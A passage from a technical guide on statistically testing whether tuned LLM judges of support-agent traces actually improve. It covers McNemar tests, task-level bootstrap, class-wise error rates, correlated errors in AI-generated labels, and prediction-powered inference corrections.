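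## Testing whether the improvement is real and carries over

The shop did not look at its test set during tuning, so it can now use the set to check whether the tuned judge is better than the starting judge. A close result illustrates the method best, so suppose the shop has also tuned a judge for a second criterion, whether the agent checked the customer's identity before changing an order. The test set for this criterion also has 120 traces from 30 tasks. Human reviewers passed 96 of the traces and failed 24. The starting judge gets 96 traces right and the tuned judge gets 105, a rise from 80% to 87.5%.

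### Comparing two frozen judges on the same traces

1. Freeze both judges. Write down which measure matters most and which statistical test the team will use.
2. Run both judges on every test trace, giving them the same information.
3. Count the traces that both judges get right, that only one gets right, and that neither gets right.
4. Calculate a p-value and an interval for the gain, keeping the runs of each task together.
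5. Repeat the counts separately for human-passed and human-failed traces.
6. Compare the tuned judge with a rule that always gives the more common verdict.

The third step might give this:

| | Starting judge right | Starting judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned judge right | 91 | 14 |
| Tuned judge wrong | 5 | 10 |

The judges do equally well on 101 of the traces, so the evidence for a difference comes from the other 19. Tuning gained 14 correct verdicts and lost 5. If the two judges were equally accurate, each of those 19 traces would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 19 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 5, in either direction:

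$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{19}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{19} = \frac{2 \times 16{,}664}{524{,}288} = 0.064$$

Two equally good judges would therefore produce a split like this about 6% of the time. The probability that the improvement is false is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible an improvement was beforehand.

The same rise from 96 to 105 can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many verdicts changed:

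| Gained | Lost | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 24 | 15 | 0.20 |

Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone, or by comparing a separate error bar for each judge. Arawjo drew repeated samples of 20 support tickets to compare eight prompts, and found that error bars of one standard error overlapped in all but 0.1% of cases.

The exact test is somewhat too cautious when few verdicts change. After comparing several tests in simulations, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts the probability of the observed split at half weight. For a split of 14 against 5, the mid-p value is 0.041, which is below the usual 0.05 cut-off, while the exact test's p-value is above it. Because the choice of test can change the conclusion, the shop should make it before seeing the counts.

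For the size of the gain, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one trace to each of the two counts. With $g$ gained, $l$ lost and $n$ traces, let $u = (g+1)/(n+2)$ and $v = (l+1)/(n+2)$. The 95% interval is:

$$u - v \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{n+2}}$$

Here it runs from 0.1 to 14.6 points. The tuned judge could be hardly any better, or much better.

### Resampling whole tasks

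Both calculations treat the 120 traces as independent, but the traces come from 30 tasks. Suppose the tuned judge gained three traces on each of two tasks, two on each of two more, and one on each of another four, and lost two traces on one task and one on each of three others. Its score on the remaining 18 tasks didn't change.

A group bootstrap takes this clustering into account. A program draws 30 tasks at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and includes all four runs of a task each time it is drawn. Each trace keeps its verdicts from both judges. The program calculates the gain for each of 10,000 such draws and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains. For these counts, the range is about −2 to 17 points, which includes zero.

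McNemar's test also has a group version. If the judges were equally good, each task's net change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The 12 changed tasks allow 4,096 combinations of gains and losses, and 800 of them produce a net change of at least nine traces in either direction. The p-value is therefore 800 / 4,096, or 0.20. The shop should report this figure rather than 0.064, because the tuned judge's gains are concentrated in a few tasks.

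Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow for small samples, which rarely contain the unusual cases that would widen them. With 20 tickets, the simplest bootstrap interval in Arawjo's comparison contained the true difference between two prompts 88% of the time instead of 95%, and a method designed to correct for skewed data did so 82% of the time. In the wider simulations, no bootstrap method reached 95% on paired pass-or-fail data even with 100 items, and Arawjo advises against using any of them with fewer than 100 items.

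Those simulations used independent items. For the shop, the number of tasks matters more than the number of traces, and its 30 tasks are well below 100. A simple alternative to the bootstrap is to average the gain within each task and put an ordinary t interval around the mean of the 30 values, which gives −2.7 to 17.7 points. Neither the t interval nor the bootstrap is reliable for TNR if the 24 fails come from only eight tasks. If both judges catch every fail, the bootstrap interval is exactly zero to zero.

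With a large test set, ignoring some grouping among tasks can leave the conclusion unchanged. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* reports a gain of 0.079, with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107 computed by resampling 500 tasks, although they covered only 254 topics. There were about two tasks per topic, so if scores on the same topic always changed together, the interval would be 1.4 times as wide and would still exclude zero.

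The shop's result doesn't show that tuning failed. If the true gain were 7.5 points and the judges differed on the same share of traces, the shop would need about 220 independent traces for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. The clustering in this example raises that to about 410 traces, or roughly 100 tasks with four runs each.

### Two baselines, and two kinds of error

The first baseline is the starting judge, because the claim is that tuning improved it. The second is the majority verdict, which here means passing every trace. That rule gets 96 of the 120 right, the same as the starting judge. Compared with that rule, the tuned judge gets 15 more failed traces right but 6 more passed traces wrong, which gives an exact p of 0.08 even before allowing for the grouping.

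A judge's starting prompt can be less accurate than always giving the majority verdict. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, tuned judges for support agents at Nubank, a financial company. One judge assessed whether the agent had verified the customer's input. Its starting prompt was right on 68.9% of test conversations and its tuned prompt on 88.9%, while always giving the majority verdict was right on 77.8%. Tuning therefore added 20 points over the starting prompt, but the tuned judge beat the majority verdict by only about 11.

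Comparing an optimised prompt only with a weak starting prompt exaggerates what the optimiser achieved. If someone could write a much better starting prompt in an afternoon, the team should test that prompt too. In the deep-research study, a hand-written version of the rules GEPA discovered achieved most of the same gain.

Accuracy also hides which errors tuning removed. For the identity judge, the full results are:

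| | Starting judge | Tuned judge | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-passed traces judged correctly | 78 of 96 | 90 of 96 | 13 | 1 |
| Human-failed traces judged correctly | 18 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 1 | 4 |

TPR rose from 81% to 94%, but TNR fell from 75% to 62.5%. The two rates sum to 1.56 for both judges, so the tuned judge is more lenient but no better at telling good traces from bad ones. Accuracy rose only because four-fifths of the test traces are passes. On a set with equal numbers of passes and fails, both judges would be 78% accurate.

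McNemar's test also works within each class. If we ignore the grouping, the exact p is 0.002 for the rise in TPR and 0.38 for the fall in TNR. The test set has 24 fails, too few to rule out a large drop in TNR, even though the measured fall isn't significant. If the shop wants the judge to catch agents who skip the identity check, it should keep the starting judge. It could have avoided this dilemma by deciding before the test to reject any judge with a lower TNR.

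### The judge's own variation

A judge's verdicts can flip between identical runs, and Sun and colleagues found that 6–9% did. At a flip rate of 8%, two runs of the same judge on the shop's test set would differ on about ten traces. Many of the 19 verdicts that changed in the comparison may therefore have nothing to do with tuning. This noise doesn't favour either judge on average, but it makes a real difference harder to detect.

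The shop can measure the noise by running each frozen judge five times on every test trace. For each trace, it calculates how often each judge was right, subtracts one figure from the other, and averages the differences over tasks. Counting the five runs as five traces would be a mistake, because it would turn 14 gains and 5 losses into 70 and 25 and reduce the p-value to less than 0.00001 without adding any new traces.

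If production will use one verdict per trace, the shop should report the average score over single runs. A majority vote of five runs is a different judge that costs five times as much, and the shop may claim the vote's accuracy only if it will also vote in production. It should choose between the two before the test instead of picking the best run afterwards.

Gupta and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and their published intervals cover only the variation between those repeats. For the tuned input-verification judge, the interval is 88.9% ± 0.00 points. There were 90 labels for this criterion and 30% went into the test set, so the judge was probably right on 24 of 27 conversations. The Wilson interval for that result is 72–96%. The repeats show that the judge was consistent on those 27 conversations, but not how it would do on others.

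A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still depend on irrelevant details of its prompt. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) asked four small models four yes-or-no questions about each of 49 chatbot answers. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their replies. One model, Phi-4-mini, agreed with the reference on 71.9% of questions in their original order but only 60.7% when Dussert rearranged them. The shop should try a few harmless prompt changes like this on its development traces. If they shift the score as much as tuning did, the gain may depend on the exact layout of the prompt.

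### Reading the development and test gains together

As in Ji's experiment, the shop should compare each set's gain over the starting judge, not the raw scores.

| Development score | Test score | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Tuning helps on new tasks | Report the test gain and its interval, then check later traces |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The choice was lucky, the new rules fit only the tuning traces, or the true gain is too small to detect | Keep the old judge, add development traces or compare fewer versions, and collect a new test set |
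| Stays flat | Stays flat | Tuning changed little, or something outside the prompt limits the judge | Check the labels, the rule and what the judge can see, then try another judge model |

If the development score doesn't rise, the shop has no reason to use the test set and can save those traces for a better candidate.

Both gains are noisy, so the pattern isn't always clear. Suppose the identity judge gained 12 traces out of 92 in development, or 13 points, and 7.5 points on the test set, a gap of 5.5 points. If the judges differ on about 16% of traces, chance alone could easily make two such gains differ by 10 points, and the clustering of runs makes this figure larger. The gain also normally shrinks somewhat on the test set, because the shop picked the winning prompt for its high development score.

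The second row of the table is also common. In *Build, Judge, Optimize*, Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune the individual agents in DoorDash's grocery-shopping assistant. Every agent improved on the test split except the one that searched for customers' preferences. They think this agent overfitted when the optimiser chose between its prompts. A team that checked only the average across agents could have missed this.

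### What three published gains rest on

The Nubank study has the strongest design of the three. Three operations analysts labelled each conversation, and the majority vote became the reference. Gupta and colleagues used 40% of the labels for training and 30% for development, and kept 30% for the test. They also reported both baselines:

| Criterion | Test conversations, at 30% of the labels | Majority verdict | Starting prompt | Tuned prompt |
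|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | About 266 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 27 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Check of card delivery data | About 245 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness of the response | About 74 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The delivery-data gain is convincing. Even in the least favourable case, where the two prompts never failed on the same conversation, there would be about 103 gains and 66 losses, which gives a p-value of 0.006. The conciseness gain is about two conversations, far too few to distinguish from luck.

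The card-reissue gain of about 11 conversations could be real or due to chance. If 13 conversations were gained and 2 lost, p would be 0.007, but if 45 were gained and 34 lost, it would be 0.26. The published accuracies fit both cases. For input verification, the tuned judge beat the majority verdict by three conversations, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. The evidence that it beat the starting prompt is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.03 to 0.06 in the most favourable case. These p-values assume that the conversations are independent, and accuracy alone doesn't show how the gains divide between TPR and TNR.

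The accuracy reported for the starting prompt in the card-reissue result also needs explaining. Gupta and colleagues write that GPT-4.1-mini with this prompt gave every test conversation the same verdict, which could be right for at most 51% of them, but their results table lists 77.8% for the same model and prompt.

The evidence for the shopping-assistant judge is much weaker. In the text of Herrera and colleagues' paper, agreement with human reviewers rises from 84.1% before GEPA to 91.4% after, a gain of 7.3 points. In their table, it rises from 88.47% to 93.45%, a gain of 5.0 points. Both pairs of figures can be calculated from the same four rows. The first pair is the plain average of three areas (shopping, personalisation and conversation), and the second is a weighted average that also includes safety, where agreement was 100% throughout.

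Herrera and colleagues don't state how many labelled traces they used for the judge or whether they withheld any of them from GEPA, and they report no significance test. The tuned prompt contains some very specific rules, including one that pre-inflated balloons must be described as "inflated". Such rules may be correct, but a score on the traces they came from couldn't show whether they help on other traces. They also argue that yes-or-no checks make the judge's scores identical on every run. But the flips that Sun and colleagues recorded were in pass-or-fail verdicts, so the format alone doesn't guarantee identical scores.

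Dussert added five worked examples per criterion to the judge's prompt and scored 44 cases. Overall agreement rose by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 points for three models and fell by 0.2 for the fourth. The fourth model's agreement rose by 43.7 points on the criterion of resistance to injected instructions and fell by 30 on human oversight, changes that can't be seen in the overall figure.

Dussert estimates that with ten cases per criterion, an agreement rate is uncertain by about 30 points either way, because the four answers about one case aren't independent. By the same reasoning, a rate over 44 cases is uncertain by about 14 points. A paired comparison could be more precise, but it requires knowing how many cases were gained and how many were lost. Dussert calls the experiment preliminary and wrote all the reference labels alone.

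The judge may also have seen some of the 44 cases before. Five examples for each of five criteria make 25, and the collection has 49 cases. If the examples came from that collection and stayed the same throughout, at most 24 cases were unseen, so at least 20 of the 44 scored cases would have had their answers in a prompt. Taking examples from elsewhere, or leaving each case's own answer out of the prompt, would avoid the problem.

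### From one test set to other traces

To find out whether a gain on the test set holds elsewhere, the shop should run both the starting judge and the tuned judge on a second set of traces, such as those from a new product line, a later month or a new agent model. It needs the starting judge for comparison because the new traces may be harder for both judges, which would lower the tuned judge's accuracy even if its advantage stayed the same.

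Differences between slices are easy to overinterpret. Suppose the identity judge gained 10 traces and lost 2 on 60 runs of an older agent, but gained 4 and lost 3 on 60 runs of a newer one. The net gains are 13.3 and 1.7 points. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise about 30% of the time if the 14 gains and 5 losses were split between the two agents at random. The shop therefore needs more runs of the newer agent before concluding that tuning helps only with the older one.

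A new agent needs particular care because the judge may make different mistakes on it. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data on two versions of a feedback tool. The judge agrees closely with human scores overall, but it favours long answers, and the new version writes shorter ones. The new version is 1.5 points better out of 25, yet the judge rates it 0.08 points lower than the old one. A correction based on 15 human-scored answers per version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. Human labels from the old agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

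After release, the shop should label a small random batch of new traces every month. For corrections like the one above, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version of the system, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

A batch of 60 can reveal only a large change. Accuracy would have to fall about 12 points below the 87.5% on the test set before chance became an unlikely explanation. TNR would have to fall by roughly 34 points, because the batch would contain only about 12 fails. The shop can detect smaller changes only by combining several months of batches, and only if it hasn't changed the judge during that time.

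Business results can provide another check. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of the card-delivery agent and found that customers were more satisfied with the versions in which the judges found fewer failures. This suggests that the judges measure something customers care about. The comparison isn't evidence that tuning improved the judges, because nobody checked whether judges with the starting prompts would have predicted satisfaction equally well.

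### After the test set has been used

Someone who sees the identity judge's lower TNR will be tempted to add a rule about missed checks and rerun the test. The second score would no longer be independent of the test set, because the first one prompted the change. The bias may be small if the person saw only the four counts, but it could be large if they read the missed traces. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments like this to p-hacking, or repeating an analysis until it gives a significant result. The same traces also become unsuitable for correcting production figures, because the judge now makes fewer mistakes on them than on other traces.

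Running more tests also raises the chance that a useless change appears to work. If the shop tests five useless changes at the 0.05 level and the results are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is up to 23%. If the team planned all five versions in advance, it can control this risk by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, so that each version needs a p-value below 0.01. This correction doesn't make a test set valid again after someone has used it to write new rules.

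Dussert built a panel of judges by choosing, for each criterion, the model that had agreed best with the reference on the available cases, then scored the panel on those same cases. The panel reached 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single model. Because it takes the highest score on every criterion, a panel built this way can never do worse than the best single model on the cases used to choose it. Testing whether the 3.5-point advantage is real would require new cases.

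Once the shop decides to change the judge again, it should move the 120 used traces into the development set, or into training if someone will read them. A larger development set will make the next choice more reliable. The next test set has to come from new tasks. If the shop labels 60 random traces a month, it can replace the old test set in two months, as long as whoever edits the prompt doesn't see those traces and nobody uses their results to revise the judge.

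If the shop can't afford new labels, it should publish the first test score alongside the version it measured, and call any later score on those traces a development score. A rerun is still a fair measurement if the shop hasn't used the test to choose anything, for instance when a provider replaces the underlying model and the prompt stays the same. But if the shop then uses that result to choose between the two models, it needs to test the chosen one on new traces too.

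## AI-generated labels as stand-ins for human ones

The shop needs two months of human labelling to replace a used test set, while a strong model could label the same traces in an afternoon for a few dollars. These labels can help improve a judge. Combining a large batch of machine verdicts with a few human labels can also give a more precise measure of an agent's performance than the human labels alone. The judge's own test set still needs human labels, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the labelling model.

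### How models produce labels

The most direct method is to have a stronger model label the trace using the written rule. The shop can give that model information the judge won't have, such as the order database, or let it reason for much longer. A model produced most of the reference ratings in Wahi's study of code quality, so, as Wahi acknowledges, the agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. All the models in the study also came from one family.

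Several models can vote instead. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked synthetic labels for e-commerce with a panel of 21 judge configurations, and the panel was more accurate than any single member. A plain majority vote is usually enough. Zhu and colleagues compared simple ways of combining votes with a table that stores a separate learned answer for every pattern of votes. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns, so most patterns get very few human labels. The simple methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and 11 of those differences were statistically significant. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used 100 human-labelled examples to pick a voting rule for each of eight factuality datasets, and got plain majority every time.

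A model can also turn the results of automatic checks into a verdict with a reason. Mabrouk's airline demonstration also uses generated labels. For the refund policy, a program would compare the purchase and refund dates, and the model would explain which step broke the limit. The program will rarely get the dates wrong, but it can't detect whether the agent misled the customer, and it may mark a harmless choice as a failure, as the rule-based scorer did in Verma's study. The model can also give the wrong reason for a correct verdict.

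### What agreement with AI labels implies

Suppose the judge agrees with the AI labels on 90 of 100 traces, and the AI labels agree with the human labels on 85 of them. The judge could then agree with the human labels on anywhere from 75 to 95 traces, so 85 is not a guaranteed minimum.

With only two possible verdicts, the judge and the human disagree when exactly one of two things happens: the judge departs from the AI label, or the AI label departs from the human. If all 10 of the judge's departures fall on the AI labeller's 15 mistakes, the judge corrects those 10 and disagrees with humans on only five traces. If none of them do, it disagrees with humans on 25. With $a$ as the judge's agreement with the AI labels and $b$ as the AI labels' agreement with humans, the judge's agreement with humans $h$ lies in this range:

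$$|a+b-1| \;\le\; h \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

If the two kinds of departure are independent, the earlier formula for wrong human labels applies and gives 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%.

| Judge agrees with AI labels | Lowest agreement with humans | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 71% | 95% |
| 90% | 75% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A judge that matches the AI labels perfectly also copies all their mistakes, so tuning it from 90% to 100% agreement could lower its true accuracy from 95% to 85%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a stronger version of this. If several pass-or-fail classifiers are each right wherever the labelling model is right, and on some other cases too, scoring them against that model's labels exactly reverses their ranking by true accuracy. With the AI labels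 above, a judge that is right on 88% of traces would score 97%, one that is right on 95% would score 90%, and a perfect judge would score 85%.

Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an AI labeller correctly passes 228 of the shop's 240 good traces but catches only 36 of the 60 bad ones. Its labels are 88% accurate. A judge that returns the same verdicts has a TNR of 100% when measured against the AI labels, but only 60% against the human ones.

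The shop can narrow the range only by finding out which traces the AI labels get wrong. That requires human labels on the same traces, and the shop could then compare the judge with those labels directly.

### Why models share mistakes

Mistakes in AI-generated labels usually lower a judge's measured score, as careless human labellers' mistakes do, but they can raise it if the judge makes the same mistakes. Suppose the judge and the AI labeller are each right on 90% of traces. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of traces. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they disagree on a share $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (1-\rho)$. At $\rho$ = 0.56, for example, they agree on 92%. The AI labels overstate this judge's accuracy when the correlation is above about 0.44.

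Correlations this high occur among current models. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three models come from different companies and were right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Dividing the number of judges in a panel by the design effect, as the shop did for repeated runs of one task, gives the effective number of independent judges:

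| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 frontier models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 10 judges built from 5 open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number describes how precisely the panel's average error is known and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The three frontier models' majority vote was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs. On 300 pairs about safety, it was right on 68%, slightly below the models' average individual accuracy of 71%.

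Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The models were older, but 100 people labelled each item, which made the reference unusually good. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

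This appears to conflict with *SynthAVE*, where the panel did better, so a team can't assume that either result will hold for its own traces. The team also needs human labels to find out which single model is best.

Unanimous votes can also be wrong. All nine models agreed on 319 of Kohli's items, and 29 of those verdicts were incorrect. A team that sends only split votes to humans would miss such mistakes.

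Using models from different families does not always help. In *SynthAVE*, error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the frontier figure on RewardBench. The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was only 0.07, but a mixed panel of eleven models was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models because the open-weight models were much weaker.

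Nobody has established what causes the correlation. Models may share training data, training methods and blind spots. Hossain and colleagues tested one explanation by fine-tuning three small models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and the correlation fell slightly instead of rising. All these studies used short texts or pairs of answers, so the figures for long agent traces could be higher or lower.

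Two other biases depend on how the models involved are related. Self-preference means that a model rates its own output too highly, so the model that ran the agent is a poor choice for labelling its traces. Preference leakage involves a model that generates training data, a student model that learns from the data, and a judge that scores the student. *Preference Leakage* defines the bias as the extra score the student gets because the judge is related to the data generator, compared with the score from an equally capable but unrelated judge.

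The shop could have a similar problem if a model writes the labels and reasons used to tune the judge, because the judge may pick up that model's reading of the refund policy. If the same model then labels the test set, the judge will score well for applying that reading, even if it is wrong. Using a different model for the test labels would remove the most direct link between the tuning and test labels, but not the mistakes that most strong models share.

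### Uses where mistakes can be caught

If a mistake in a training label makes the judge worse, a human-labelled test set will show it, but no later step will reveal a mistake in the test set itself. AI labels are therefore suitable for the work before the final measurement.

**Training feedback.** A model can cheaply write hundreds of the reasons that a prompt optimiser learns from. A wrong reason can lead the optimiser to add a wrong rule to the prompt, so someone should check each new rule against the refund policy. This takes much less time than checking every label.

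**Early screening.** The shop could run 20 prompt versions on 1,000 AI-labelled traces, discard the clearly worse ones and compare the rest on the human-labelled development set. If 15% of the AI labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent of the judge's, a true five-point difference between two versions shrinks to 3.5 points. If the judge and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes, the comparison may favour the version that best imitates the labeller, so the shop shouldn't use AI labels to choose between close candidates.

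An AI labeller can help people find rare failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 production traces break the policy, and the labeller flags 80% of the bad traces and 10% of the good ones. It flags 135 traces, of which 40 are real violations. People would have to read about 800 random traces to find as many. A person checks every flagged trace, so the labeller's false alarms add reading time but don't put wrong labels into the data.

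The AI labeller misses ten violations, which are spread among 865 unflagged traces. A judge with the same blind spots will probably miss them too, so humans should also read a random sample of the traces the labeller didn't flag.

### Auditing the labels by class

The shop should audit AI labels before using them for training or screening. Suppose a model has labelled 2,000 traces, passing 1,700 and failing 300.

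1. Write down the intended use and the rule for rejecting the labels.
2. Draw 40 traces at random from those the AI passed and 40 from those it failed, with at most one from each task. Include traces on which a panel was unanimous.
3. Shuffle the 80 traces and have people label them under the written rule, without seeing the AI's verdicts or reasons.
4. Count the confirmed labels separately for each AI verdict.
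5. Accept the labels only if people confirm at least 37 of the 40 in both groups.
6. If either group falls short, revise the labelling prompt or model and repeat the audit on new traces.

With 37 of 40 confirmed, the 95% interval for that group starts at about 80%. A labeller whose fail labels are right 95% of the time would meet this standard in about 86% of audits, compared with about 3% for one whose fail labels are right 80% of the time. The cut-off is a judgement. A team that only wants to find rare failures can skip the rule, because people will check the flagged traces anyway.

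Suppose people confirm 38 of the 40 passes and 30 of the 40 fails. Weighted by the size of each group, the labels are 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 92% accurate. The shop should still reject them for training, because a quarter of the fail labels are wrong and an optimiser learns most of its rules from fails.

Two of the 40 passes checked were wrong. If the same 5% of all 1,700 passes are wrong, the AI has missed 85 violations and found 225, so its TNR is 73%. But with only 40 passes checked, the true share of wrong passes could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, which puts the TNR between roughly 45% and 90%. An audit this small can show that the labels are bad enough to reject, but it can't show that the AI finds nearly all the violations.

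Afterwards, the shop can add the 80 human labels to its training or development set, keeping in mind that half of them come from traces the AI labelled as fails.

### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Once a judge has passed its own test, the shop can use it to estimate how often the agent follows the policy in production. The judge's raw pass rate needs correcting first, because the judge passes some traces that break the policy and fails some that follow it. Dorner and colleagues show that when a judge agrees with human labels 90% of the time, its pass rate can be up to 10 points too high or too low. Two versions of an agent could therefore differ by almost 20 points and the judge could still rank the worse one higher.

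Suppose the shop's refund judge passes 85% of 10,000 production traces. Its test set gave a TPR of 0.94 (90 of 96) and a TNR of 0.83 (20 of 24). If a share $\pi$ of production traces truly pass, the judge will pass most of those and a few of the rest:

$$\text{judge's pass rate} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the sensitivity-specificity correction introduced earlier. Sensitivity is another name for TPR and specificity for TNR. With the unrounded rates:

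$$\pi = \frac{0.85 + 0.833 - 1}{0.9375 + 0.833 - 1} = 0.886$$

The true pass rate is near 89%. In every 1,000 traces, about 886 comply, and the judge passes 831 of them. It also passes 19 of the 114 violations, which gives a raw pass rate of 85%. For any judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a single value of the true pass rate, which is about 73% for this judge by Lee and colleagues' formula. The raw pass rate is too low when the true rate is above that value and too high when it is below.

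Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes the correction without estimating TPR and TNR. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023. It takes the machine's average over all the production traces and subtracts the machine's average error on the $n$ human-labelled ones. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = \text{judge's pass rate} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{judge}_i - \text{human}_i)$$

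The judge passed 94 of the 120 test traces and humans passed 96, so the judge's average error is −2/120, or −1.7 percentage points. Correcting for this error raises the pass rate from 85% to 86.7%.

The methods give different answers because they make different assumptions about what stays the same between the test set and production. PPI assumes that the average error does, while the sensitivity-specificity correction assumes that TPR and TNR do and lets the average error change with the share of violations. The judge passed 78% of the test traces but 85% of the production traces, so production may contain fewer violations. If so, 89% is the better estimate. But with only 30 tasks in the test set, the gap could also be due to chance, in which case PPI has the advantage of being more precise.

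A refinement called PPI++ decides how heavily to rely on the judge. It starts from the human pass rate on the labelled traces and adds a weighted adjustment:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI++}} = \text{human pass rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate in production} - \text{judge's rate on the labelled traces})$$

The formula does not use the judge's verdicts when $\lambda$ = 0 and is ordinary PPI when $\lambda$ = 1. The best $\lambda$ rises with the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, and is about 0.73 for the refund judge.

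The table compares 95% margins of error when there are 120 independent human labels, the true pass rate is 80% and the number of machine verdicts is unlimited.

| Method | TPR 0.94, TNR 0.83 | TPR 0.90, TNR 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±7.2 points | ±7.2 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | ±6.3 | ±10.1 |
| PPI | ±5.2 | ±6.7 |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 | ±5.8 |

With the weaker judge, the sensitivity-specificity correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge, because it divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which has fallen from 0.77 to 0.60. The order of the methods agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction in large samples. The proof assumes that the human-labelled traces are a random sample of the traces being measured.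 Lee and colleagues prefer the older sensitivity-specificity correction because it stays unbiased when the mix of passes and fails changes.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias in exchange for less random variation. Their method estimates the pass rate, TPR and TNR together, and uses the human labels to limit how far the two error rates can stray. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels, which makes the method promising for small teams, but these are best cases.

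### Which human labels a correction can use

Labels used to tune the judge must not be reused for the correction. Suppose the refund judge has a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.96 on its training traces. Using those rates, the shop would correct its 85% figure to 86.2% instead of 88.6%, and the interval would be too narrow.

PPI also needs a random sample of the traces being measured, or weights that correct for the difference. Suppose the shop enriched its labelled set to 48 passes and 48 fails, and the judge wrongly failed three of the passes and wrongly passed eight of the fails. The judge then overstates the pass rate in that set by 5/96, or 5.2 points, so unweighted PPI would lower the production figure from 85% to 79.8%. The sensitivity-specificity correction would give 88.6% from the same labels.

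If the shop knows each trace's chance of selection, it can fix PPI by weighting each trace by one divided by that chance. Neither method can correct for violations that the shop's search could never have found.

The labels should also come from the agent version the shop is measuring. Suppose a newer agent also complies 80% of the time, but its violations are more convincing and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge passes 83% of the new agent's traces. If the shop corrects that figure with the judge's TPR and TNR on the old agent, it gets 86% and reports a six-point improvement that didn't happen. Li found that judges accepted more failed patches from stronger coding agents, so this is a realistic worry.

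In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the problem on exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. The values for maths answers were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident but wrong ranking in one of the two subjects. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

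Fiedler therefore recommends reporting TPR + TNR − 1 for each model and the difference between the models, each with an interval. An interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing labels, because a small sample can miss a real difference. The safest approach is to label some traces from every agent version.

### How few labels are too few

Arawjo's evalstats, an open-source Python package, applies PPI++ to judge scores and enforces the minimum of 15 human labels for each version of an agent. Arawjo chose that minimum partly from simulations and partly because earlier work found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. Both the minimum and the recommended 30 are for correcting an average, not for measuring TNR. If 20% of traces fail, 15 labels include about three failures and 30 include about six.

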